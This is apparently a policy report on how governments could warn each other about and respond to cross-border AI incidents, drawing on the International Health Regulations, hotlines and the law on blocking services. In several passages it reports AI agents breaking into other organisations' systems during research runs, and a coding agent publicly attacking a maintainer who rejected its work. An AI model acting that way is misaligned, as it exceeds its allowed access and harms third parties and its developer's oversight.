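The Regulations depend on governments reporting outbreaks early and, in return, other governments limiting their restrictions. Neither side kept to this during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes delays in reporting the first cases in Wuhan and perceived delays in China's response to WHO's request for verification. By 3 April 2020, 96 countries had imposed border measures.

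A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism within days, while most of the benefit goes to other countries, which gain time to prepare. Suppose that a government that reports would lose R from restrictions and receive help worth H. If it keeps quiet, the outbreak comes to light anyway with probability p, and the government then loses D from restrictions and lost trust. A government that cared only about its own losses would report when R − H is less than p × D.

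Article 43 should reduce the restrictions that other countries impose on a country that reports an outbreak (R), Article 44 should increase the help it receives (H), and WHO's power to follow up unofficial reports increases the chance that an unreported outbreak is discovered (p). The responses to Ebola and Omicron showed that Article 43 does little to restrain frightened governments, and Article 44's promise of help is vague. The pressure to report therefore comes mostly from the chance of being found out and from many health officials' desire to protect people.

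The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), a group of outside experts, called it "untenable" that governments did not take their obligations under the Regulations seriously. WHO's later review rejected sanctions as inappropriate and of little value. It favored rewarding prompt notification with money, equipment or medicines. It also considered insurance that would pay out when an outbreak began, with lower premiums for well-prepared countries. A payout would make it less costly to report an outbreak honestly, but the review noted that some insured governments might spend less on preparation.

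### The 2024 amendments

States amended the Regulations in 2024, and the changes took effect on 19 September 2025 (WHO, *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force*, 2025). The amendments add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so. Each state must also name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. Developing countries asked for a new fund, but the amendments instead created a body to coordinate existing ones. A new committee of states will help countries implement the rules but can't punish them for failing to do so.

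The amendments do little to make reporting safer. The only significant change to Article 43 lets WHO's Director-General help governments talk when one objects to another's restrictions. States also rejected a proposed "early action alert" for events that need WHO's advice but fall short of an emergency.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, including Canada, Germany, Israel and the United States. Seven did so only because their parliaments had not yet approved the changes, but the American objection was political, and the United States left WHO in January 2026. The United States also has most of the leading AI developers, and it would probably be just as reluctant to give an international body similar powers over AI incidents.

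WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, which relies on the Regulations to determine when there is an emergency. The agreement could not open for signature until states had agreed an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits that come from them, such as vaccines. It also needs sixty ratifications to take effect, and it was still not in force in 2026.

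### What would work for AI

The flowchart is probably the most useful part to copy. SARS showed that a list of known dangers can miss a new one, and the fixed categories in the American AI laws have a similar weakness. The Regulations' questions can cover events that nobody foresaw. In the Hugging Face attack, an official who learned that hundreds of agents had broken into another company could have said, without waiting for a damage estimate, that this was unusual and might spread. AI would need its own criteria, but they could also be written as a flowchart of questions.

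A power to demand verification would also help, but it would have to cover the source state. Under the Regulations, the main duty to report falls on the state where the outbreak is happening. For an AI intrusion, that would be the affected state, which may know very little, so the source state would need a duty to answer as well. In the four days between Hugging Face's notice and OpenAI's discovery that the agents were its own, an international body could have asked every government with a leading AI developer on its territory for an initial reply within 24 hours. The US government might have truthfully replied that nobody knew, but the question could have led OpenAI to check its logs sooner.

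Article 43's duty to give reasons would be the easiest to adopt. A government that blocks a foreign AI system could be expected to tell the source state within 48 hours what it has blocked and why, whatever the legal limits on blocking. It should also review the block after days rather than months, because a developer may repair a fault quickly. Many governments would ignore such a rule, as many ignored Article 43 during Ebola. But those that complied would give the developer a chance to correct a mistake and show other countries what had worked.

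The incentive problem would carry over too. Suppose a country with good monitoring finds copies of a harmful agent on its servers and announces it. Other countries might filter its traffic while leaving countries that had never looked for copies connected. The reporting country would then be in South Africa's position, and its neighbours would learn to monitor less closely.

### Where the comparison fails

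Evidence of an outbreak is spread among patients, doctors and laboratories, many of them outside the government's control. Anybody with a sample and the right equipment can identify a virus, and a laboratory in Lyon found the cause of Guinea's outbreak. With an AI agent, most of the evidence is in the developer's logs, so similar regulations for AI would achieve little unless domestic law also required developers to report promptly.

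The time limits would also be too long. A government can take 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify WHO, which is reasonable for a disease whose symptoms take days or weeks to appear. The main attack on Hugging Face reached its peak within three days of starting.

But a developer can often switch an AI system off at its source. Health officials can't do that to a virus, which is partly why they turn to borders. In an AI incident, calling the developer will often do more good than restricting a whole country's traffic.

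Openness is also riskier with software flaws than with viruses. Laboratories everywhere can use the published genome of a new virus to design tests, but the details of a software flaw help attackers as well as defenders, and governments have their own reasons for keeping flaws secret. Confidential reports, like those WHO receives, would reduce the risk, but only if governments trusted the recipient.

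WHO receives notifications, follows up rumours, declares emergencies and tracks restrictions, and it has a contact in almost every government. No organisation does this for AI. The UN's scientific panel on AI assesses evidence but has no emergency role. Governments could still borrow parts of WHO's system without creating a new agency. The Regulations allow neighbouring countries to arrange direct and rapid exchange of health information. Two governments could similarly agree to answer each other's questions about a suspected AI incident within a few hours.

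## How does a warning reach another government, and when should it be sent?

Governments already have several channels for warning each other about a computer emergency, most of which they set up with hackers in mind. The channel meant for AI, between the United States and China, still has no published rules on who answers it or what counts as an emergency.

| Channel | Members | Subject | Who answers | Is a reply owed? |
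|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer emergency response teams | Hundreds of government and company teams | Attacks, malware and software flaws | Technicians on duty | Generally not |
| UN directory of points of contact | More than 100 governments | Serious cyber incidents | A diplomat and a technical official | No, though UN experts recommend acknowledging a notice |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, without China | Testing of advanced models | Institute staff | No |
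| US-China channel | The two governments | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents" | Not announced | Not announced |

### Technicians, diplomats and testers

Computer emergency response teams are the quickest way to pass on technical facts. The first opened in the United States in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-spreading program, disabled thousands of machines. Two years later, teams from several countries formed an international forum. A technician can now send a colleague abroad a list of hostile addresses within minutes, with a colour code that shows how widely the recipient may share it. Developers can write to these teams too. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went to an inbox that staff opened once a day, although the Australian Signals Directorate has a cyber security hotline that takes calls around the clock.

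But a response team can't order a laboratory to stop a model, and it may see no reason to tell ministers about what looks like an ordinary software flaw, so a government also needs a political contact. The UN directory, which opened in May 2024, lets each participating state list a diplomat and a technical official. The UN's disarmament office keeps the list and sends test messages to see who answers.

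Taking part is voluntary. UN experts recommended in 2021 that a state acknowledge any notice of harmful activity coming from its territory, and added that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it. This lets an official reply in the middle of the night without committing the government to anything. But the directory serves only governments, so OpenAI could not have used it to find the right person in Canberra. It would not have helped Hugging Face much either, since the company did not know which country to look up.

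The AI safety institutes know far more about the technology. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States founded their network in November 2024 to compare ways of testing models, not to respond to warnings. Australia's institute heard about the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email, so membership did not get it the news any sooner. The institutes could still help during an incident, because their staff are well placed to judge whether a log looks like the work of an AI agent.

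### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so one of the two is likely to be the source state in many serious incidents. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At those meetings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on creating an incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

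The two governments then published separate accounts of what their leaders had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its account the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both. Each account provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

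The differences between the two governments' announcements are small but could cause trouble. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI. It said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the State Council wrote "AI", as did Xinhua, the state news agency, in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). This matters only if the two names mean different things. Many people understand superintelligence as something far more capable than any human, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting a clumsy agent could argue that it was not superintelligent. The White House also promised the next exchange "by" November, while the State Council promised it "in" November.

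Neither announcement specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notice should contain. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements left open who would staff the channel and what either side should do after an alert. The statements also set no response time.

China seems to have known that much was missing. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the talks. According to its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?"), time had been very short and the negotiators planned to take up specific problems in November. Yuyuan Tantian wanted the two sides to agree on which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which events to report and how quickly, what information to share,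 and how to deal with a failure to report. The last item would be ambitious, since even the International Health Regulations have no penalty for a government that fails to report.

Bessent gave the fullest American account in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release and keep humans in command, and he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that each government would quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models.

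That makes the source state responsible for sending the first warning, which is sensible because it can question the developer. But this arrangement doesn't suit two kinds of incident. First, a victim may want to ask whether an intruder belongs to the other country before anyone there has noticed, and Bessent described alerts, not inquiries. Second, many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so a gang in a third country could use a Chinese model to attack American hospitals. The model would be Chinese in one sense, but Beijing may know nothing about the attack and have no means of stopping it.

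### Did the November dialogue take place?

The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC afterwards that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said he opposed strong regulation of the technology.

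The September texts promised a working dialogue, which is different from a conversation between presidents. On 8 October, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The ministry referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The governments had still announced no date by 17 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as set for that month. By early December, no public sign had appeared that it had taken place. The officials may have met quietly, or counted the Shenzhen talks as the exchange. Either way, nobody had published an incident threshold, a duty desk or a deadline, so a government that needed the channel in the first week of December would have had to improvise.

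The leaders may return to the subject in December, when they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. That channel might be more suitable if a military AI system caused the incident, but neither government has explained how the two channels would work together.

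### Why some hotlines go unanswered

The most famous crisis line opened between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after a nuclear standoff over Cuba in which some diplomatic messages took hours to arrive. It used teleprinters instead of telephones so that leaders would have an exact text and time to think. Operators tested it every hour. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet leaders that American aircraft were flying to the ship, not joining the war.

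An AI incident could call for a very similar message. Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent gets into a Chinese power company's computers. China's technicians would see an intruder from the United States and probably first suspect an intelligence agency. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

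American officials have had less luck reaching Beijing in a crisis. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, the US ambassador spent about twelve hours trying to get senior Chinese officials to take his calls. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, even though the two defence ministries had had a telephone link for 15 years. The equipment worked, but Chinese officials had no agreed position to put forward or did not want to reward American conduct with a conversation.

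Tying the AI channel to trade talks brings a similar risk, because a quarrel about tariffs could stop the warnings if the finance and commerce officials who negotiated the channel also run it. The United States announced tighter limits on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit, and the disputes over chips and export controls were still open afterwards, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A desk of technical staff with standing permission to confirm receipt and pass on facts would be less exposed to such disputes. The two countries came closer to this arrangement in 2015, when they agreed to give timely responses to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity and set up a hotline for difficult cases. That cooperation lapsed within a few years, but its promise of a timely response is worth copying.

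### Eight criteria, applied to the Medicare breach

Governments also need to agree on when to use a hotline. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a flowchart of eight criteria. They started with 27 considerations from AI laws and from the rules on disease, finance, cyber security and nuclear accidents, and kept those that officials could realistically apply with the information available. They left out intent because investigators can rarely establish it at the start, and because the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. Leaving it out makes the criteria much better suited to runaway agents than the UN norms, which refer to "malicious" activity.

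The flowchart has three possible results. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should receive information or support, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The public record contains enough information to apply the flowchart to the Medicare breach, which the team did not test.

| Criterion | Question | Medicare breach |
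|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Did AI contribute to the incident, and how certain is that? | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of incident, such as military use? | Probably not, but it happened during research |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did a model's weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Depends on what "lose control" means |
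| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Yes, apparently, with break-ins by other OpenAI agents |
| 5a. Harm category | Has a recognised kind of harm occurred? | Yes, a breach of security |
| 5b. Severity | Is the harm severe or catastrophic, level 4 or 5 on the scale? | No |
| 6. Cross-border spread | Does containing it require international coordination? | Yes, because the evidence was with OpenAI |
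| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | No |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? | Yes |

Criteria 1 and 2 of the flowchart screen out incidents in which AI played no part or which the rules exclude. An incident that meets criterion 3 is escalated immediately. Any other incident is escalated if its harm reaches level 4 and crosses borders. An incident with milder harm still calls for an alert if it matters to other countries or was a near miss. The Medicare breach therefore calls for an alert. Grouping it with the agents' other break-ins under criterion 4 does not change this, because their total known harm still appears less than severe.

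Criterion 3 is the weak point because RAND's definition of loss of control can be read broadly or narrowly. On the broad reading, OpenAI lost control because it learned what its agent had done only weeks later, and the breach would go straight to "escalate". The narrow reading would require the developer to have been unable to stop the agent, and nothing suggests that OpenAI was ever unable to end the run.

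The team's results are mixed. A coding agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work led only to an alert, although nobody had identified the agent's operator. Yet a spying campaign by hackers linked to the Chinese state, who used Anthropic's Claude Code, led to immediate escalation, although people were directing the AI and Anthropic was able to shut them out. If that counts as a loss of developer control, the term is very broad. An alert still seems right for the Medicare breach, where one agent read some files and went no further. The Hugging Face attack is a much clearer case for escalation, because OpenAI took so long to recognise the agents as its own.

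Under criterion 2, a strict official could also dismiss the Medicare agent's breach before asking whether it had done any harm. The framework proposes no exclusions of its own and defers to those in existing rules. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the official could count the agent's internal training and evaluation exercise as research.

The result also depends on who applies the criteria, and when. OpenAI had the facts for an alert by 12 August. On 14 September, Services Australia thought it was dealing with "a potential vulnerability", so it could easily have answered no to criterion 1 and discarded the incident. OpenAI would then have concluded from the same flowchart that it should warn Australia, even though Australia's own agency had found nothing to warn anyone about.

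### Ten other incidents

Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through the flowchart, noting where each one stopped and what evidence was available at different times. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to find when the result would change.

The flowchart escalated five incidents: the spying campaign; the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok, which peaked at about 6,700 images an hour; psychological harm among chatbot users; a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; and a network of more than 280 websites that planted pro-Kremlin disinformation in the material chatbots learn from. It produced alerts for two more, the coding agent and an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens from that database. The flowchart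 discarded the other three, which were an alleged ricin plot in India, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The framework did best with sudden, serious events in which AI had an obvious role, and worse with harm that builds up gradually. Most individual deepfakes would have scored too low to matter, so the team had to assess them together under criterion 4. Even then, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category of the numerical scale. The team escalated both, which seems right, but it relied on its own judgment instead of the scale, so two national governments using the same scale might have disagreed about whether to escalate.

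The ricin plot shows a problem with the order of the criteria. Under criterion 3, help with a chemical or biological weapon is supposed to escalate an incident immediately, but the case had already failed criterion 1 because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Uncertainty is normal in the first hours of an emergency, and waiting for confirmation makes less sense the more dangerous the possible cause is. Criterion 1 allows for different levels of confidence, but a better rule would accept low confidence when the potential harm is very high.

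Ten incidents is a small sample, and two of them overlap because they include the same entry in the AI Incident Database. The team acknowledges that different assessors might have reached different results.

A threshold for warning another government can work only if somebody has the relevant data and governments agree on definitions of harm. The EU's AI Act uses "serious harm to a person's health" as a criterion but gives developers no way to measure it, while California's numerical thresholds are clear but so high that they miss incidents of moderate severity. The EU's rules for financial firms take a middle course, classifying an incident as major based on a combination of measurable signs, such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two member states.

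Some harm is ongoing, with no distinct beginning. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A service with users in every country always meets the test for cross-border spread, so a simple trigger would produce warnings either constantly or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring such harm as banks monitor fraud, by agreeing on categories, measuring the rate continuously, and raising an alarm when it rises abnormally. That would give an affected state a workable point at which to contact the source state. It would require continuous data from developers, who currently publish only occasional snapshots.

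### A pilot or a permanent office?

In October 2026 Singapore proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting incidents across borders. Singapore has good reason to be interested because it is a major hub for data centres, and an agent from one country could easily use a server rented there to attack another. The pilot could answer practical questions that the US-China announcements left open, such as whether the listed official answers at night and how often a first report turns out to be wrong. Without the United States, its participants would have little access to the developers whose agents caused the best-known incidents of 2026.

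American states may be able to help with that. California already receives incident reports from developers, and its emergency office could share some of them with foreign governments, although California cannot make treaties and the federal government might object. Yuyuan Tantian quotes Jerry McNerney, a state senator, as saying that California could build trust and institutions first while the federal government moved more slowly.

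Other proposals are for something permanent. In a 2025 explainer for The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, Nguyen distinguishes AI incidents from emergencies and crises and argues for preparing for crises as a goal in itself. The shutdown protocols and circuit breakers that Chatham House recommends would complement these grades, because a shutdown protocol needs a trigger and a grade is of little use unless it leads to an agreed action. Somebody would also have to run the system. The International Atomic Energy Agency has had a round-the-clock emergency centre since 2005. An AI version could be quite small, with a duty desk, a current list of contacts at governments and developers, and the authority to ask every leading developer the same question at once.

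Secrecy would limit what such an office learned, because a warning can reveal that a laboratory has a powerful unreleased model, and an affected state that reports an intruder shows how well it monitors its networks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with sharing limited technical information that is not sensitive. That would be enough for most intrusions, since the victim can protect itself without a description of the model.

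Distrust is harder to deal with, because a warning might be false. A government whose spies had been caught inside a foreign network could blame a runaway agent and use the official channel to make the excuse more credible. The recipient should therefore treat a notice as a claim to check. It can ask for logs and see whether the activity stops when the sender says it has shut the agent down. Neither test is conclusive, since a government can forge logs and call off its spies. But an honest sender could pass both quickly, and the recipient would be no worse off than if it had found the intruder without any notice.

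Too many alerts would also wear out the people who receive them. Suppose developers examine 1,000 suspicious events in a year, of which ten are serious, and their screening catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. They would send nine true alerts and about fifty false ones. A technical team can cope with that, but a president's office would soon stop paying attention. This is a good reason to separate the two audiences. Suspicions should go to the emergency response teams, and only incidents that meet the test for escalation should go to political leaders. If the technicians cannot get an answer, the step in between is a note to the diplomatic contact.

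Often nobody will be able to confirm at first that an AI is responsible, but that need not delay a warning. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent, but a less experienced victim might not. A server's operators would close the same hole and change the same passwords whether the intruder was a person or a program, so the sender can report what it has seen, state how confident it is about the cause, and correct the message later. The cause matters more for the request that follows, because only an AI developer can switch off an AI agent. A government that suspects an AI agent should ask the source state to check with its AI laboratories without waiting for proof.

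## May a state block the system or cut its own connections?

A state controls the networks on its own territory, and general international law gives foreign companies no right to offer their services there. A government can therefore normally block an AI system, or even cut its own connections to the outside world, without asking the source state or proving that that state did anything wrong. A block may annoy the developer's home government, but an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation is lawful and is known as retorsion.

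Most states have given up part of this freedom in treaties on telecommunications, human rights and trade. How much these treaties restrict a government depends largely on how many people its measure would cut off.

| Measure | Who loses access | Main legal limits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the attacked system | Users of that system | Mostly domestic law | Australia's Medicare portal, 2026 |
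| Service block | People in the country who use the service | Human rights law, trade commitments | Grok in three Asian countries, 2026 |
| Filtering foreign traffic | Anyone communicating with the filtered countries | The same, plus notice to other states if the state suspends the service | Estonian websites, 2007 |
| Internet shutdown | Nearly everyone in the area | The same, and much harder to satisfy | Tanzania, October 2025 |

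When Australia closed the Medicare portal, researchers lost a source of statistics and hardly anyone else noticed. Closing a hospital's records system would be a much harder decision, but it would still affect only the people who depend on that hospital.

### The telecommunication treaty

Almost every state belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, whose constitution is a binding treaty. Article 34 lets member states cut off private telecommunications that "may appear dangerous" to their security or contrary to their laws, public order or decency. The definition of telecommunications covers any signal sent by wire, radio or optical systems, including the commands an AI agent sends. A state that stops a private telegram must tell the sending office, unless the notice itself seems dangerous, but the article has no such rule for other traffic.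 On its wording, a government may therefore block a chatbot without telling anybody. It must still act in accordance with its national law, so the article doesn't help a government that has no domestic power to block.

Article 35 lets a state suspend the international service itself, either generally or only for certain routes or kinds of traffic. The suspension can cover incoming, outgoing or transit traffic, so even a third state that only carries an agent's commands could use the article. A state that suspends service must immediately notify every other member through the ITU's Secretary-General.

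The treaty doesn't specify where cutting off private traffic ends and suspending the service begins. A block on one chatbot probably falls under Article 34, while refusing all traffic from a country looks like a suspension under Article 35. The duty to give notice is useful during an incident because engineers abroad may otherwise waste hours looking for a broken cable. The Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) reports that deliberate disruptions are getting harder to tell from accidental failures.

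Neither article requires the measure to be necessary or proportionate, and under Article 36 states accept no responsibility towards users for damages. But Article 40 gives "absolute priority" to messages concerning safety of life, and a state can hardly give them priority on a network it has switched off. Article 40 is therefore best read as meaning that a government suspending its international service should keep a route open for such messages.

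Article 34 covers only private traffic, so it gives no right to stop a message, including a warning, from a foreign minister or ambassador. It does cover an email from a developer, even if that email contains the only warning the government will receive.

### Human rights limits

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds more than 170 states, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders. Under Article 19, a state may restrict this freedom only if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary for one of a few listed aims, including national security, public order, public health and the rights of others. Stopping an AI system that is damaging hospitals or producing sexual images of children easily falls within these aims, so disputes will nearly always be about whether the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary.

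Legality requires a law that people can read and that is precise enough to limit officials' discretion. Necessity and proportionality require the measure to be able to work, to intrude no more than other effective measures, and to do less harm than it prevents. Article 43 of the health regulations sets a similar condition for travel restrictions.

In 2011 the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, advised that restrictions on websites should generally be specific to particular content, and that generic bans on certain sites and systems are incompatible with Article 19 of the covenant. The European Court of Human Rights ruled similarly in *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A Turkish court wanted to block one website for insulting the memory of Atatürk, but officials blocked all of Google Sites, the platform that hosted it.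 A student lost access to his academic site as a result, and the European Court found a breach of his freedom of expression.

A chatbot writes a new answer for each user and sends it over an encrypted connection, so a network operator generally can't block only the harmful answers. Only the developer can be that selective, for example by disabling image editing. So unless the danger is too urgent to wait, a government should normally ask the developer to fix the fault before blocking the whole service.

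Internet shutdowns are much harder to justify. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned measures that intentionally disrupt access to information online "in violation of international human rights law". That wording allows for lawful shutdowns, but courts and human rights bodies have seldom found a shutdown lawful. The court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled against Togo's shutdown in 2020 and Senegal's in 2025. According to Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights criticised a nationwide blackout in Tanzania, and the 41 countries of the Freedom Online Coalition issued a statement opposing the growing normalisation of shutdowns during armed conflict.

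The covenant also lets a state suspend some rights, including this one, in an officially proclaimed emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must do no more than the situation strictly requires and must tell the other parties which rights it has suspended. An AI system that was disabling the power grid might create such an emergency, but the Medicare breach was far from one.

### Trade commitments

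Many states have promised under the World Trade Organization's treaty on services to let foreign suppliers into particular sectors, and a total ban can break that promise. Antigua and Barbuda used the treaty to challenge American laws against online gambling. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body treated the ban as a quota of zero. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States lost in part because it hadn't shown that it applied the same rule to American companies taking bets on horse races.

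A government that blocked a foreign AI system could rely on the public order exception, which requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A separate national security exception covers war and other emergencies in international relations. In a dispute over Russia's limits on Ukrainian transit traffic, a WTO panel held in 2019 that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. A dispute with a company over its faulty agent probably doesn't qualify, so public order is the safer defence. That defence would fail if the government blocked an American chatbot but left a local one with the same fault running.

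Trade law will rarely decide what happens during an incident, because a WTO case takes years and the WTO's appeals body has not functioned since 2019. In practice, trade law mostly gives states a reason to treat foreign and domestic systems alike.

### Three blocks on Grok

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). Users were using Grok to turn photographs of real people, including children, into nude or nearly nude images. The Philippines also blocked Grok within a week.

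Malaysia's communications regulator left the clearest record of trying a milder step before blocking. The communications minister told parliament that the regulator had sent notices on 3 and 8 January to xAI and its affiliate X Corp, which runs the social network X (Newswav, *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups*). X Corp replied on 7 and 9 January. According to Bernama, the national news agency, the regulator objected that the replies were mainly about letting users report bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design. On 11 January the regulator had internet providers block Grok's website and app, calling this a "preventive and proportionate measure".

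Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok a day earlier. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity, VOI reports in *Komdigi Temporarily Blocks Access to Grok*. The order relied on a 2020 ministerial regulation covering private online services, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*.

On 16 January, Philippine officials asked the telecommunications regulator to block Grok within 24 hours, according to SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026). (RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, dates the announcement to 15 January.) The officials cited the Cybercrime Prevention Act, which is a weak basis because in 2014 the country's Supreme Court struck down the section that let the justice department block access to data. The aim was as legitimate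 as Malaysia's, but it is less clear that the block had a basis in law.

| | Indonesia | Malaysia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 10 January | 11 January | 16 January |
| Access restored | From 1 February, conditionally | 23 January | 21 January |
| Duration | About three weeks | 12 days | 5 days |
| What the company offered | A written commitment to comply | Confirmation that safeguards were in place | A promise to end content manipulation |
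| What the government kept | Continuous checks and the option of a new ban | Monitoring of compliance | Monitoring of compliance |

The company made its most detailed promises to Indonesia. MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026) lists stronger technical safeguards, limits on certain features, tighter internal rules and procedures for responding to incidents. An Indonesian official called the conditional reopening a measured step in law enforcement, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. Marketing-Interactive quotes his warning that the ministry would not hesitate to block the service again. Malaysia lifted its block two days after a meeting with X, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance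 commitments* (2026) reports that the Philippine government restored access after a technical assessment involving several agencies.

The blocks could not have stopped all the harm. A person in another country could still use Grok to digitally undress a Malaysian woman in a photograph and post the result, and a person in Malaysia could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes traffic appear to come from elsewhere. The blocks were probably more effective as pressure on xAI. Regulators elsewhere were also pressing the company, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change the three governments caused.

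Malaysia imposed its block eight days after the first notice, which would be too slow for a faster-moving incident. If an AI system were giving patients lethal medical advice, a government could send the notice and the blocking order in the same hour, then lift the block once the developer had shown that it had fixed the fault. The order should always state what the developer must do to have the block lifted, because otherwise the developer has little reason to hurry.

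### Italy's orders to OpenAI and DeepSeek

Italy had already taken ChatGPT offline in 2023 without any network operator blocking it. On 20 March a software bug exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later the data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the leak and the lack of both a clear legal basis for training on personal data and an age check. OpenAI could not run the service there without processing that data, so it withdrew ChatGPT itself. In April the authority set out the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April with better privacy notices, a way for people to object to training on their data, and an age check.

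The authority used the same power in January 2025 against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which cooperated less. The authority had asked what personal data the company collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. By then the app had disappeared from the Italian app stores.

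If the developer obeys, ordering it to withdraw is more precise than blocking, because the developer knows its own users and can switch off the service at the source. If the company has no staff or money in the country, the government will also need app stores or network operators to act. Neither measure affects a model that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone in Italy with a powerful enough computer could keep running one while the restrictions were in force.

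### Estonia shuts out foreign traffic

In late April 2007, after the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, attackers flooded the country's government, bank and newspaper websites with junk traffic. The attacks lasted about three weeks and mattered greatly because most Estonians already banked online.

As part of the defence, Estonian banks and government bodies restricted foreign access to their sites, and *Postimees*, a leading newspaper, cut off its readers abroad. People inside Estonia could then use the sites again while engineers added capacity and filtered out the attack. But Estonians abroad could not reach their banks online, and *Postimees* could no longer report to readers abroad what was happening. The restrictions mostly applied to particular websites rather than the whole country's connections, and the sites' operators could lift them as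 the attacks eased.

The measure worked because the attack depended on a high volume of traffic, most of it from abroad. A site may well recover if a filter removes 95% of such traffic. But an intruding agent needs only one working connection, so blocking 95% of its attempts may only delay it.

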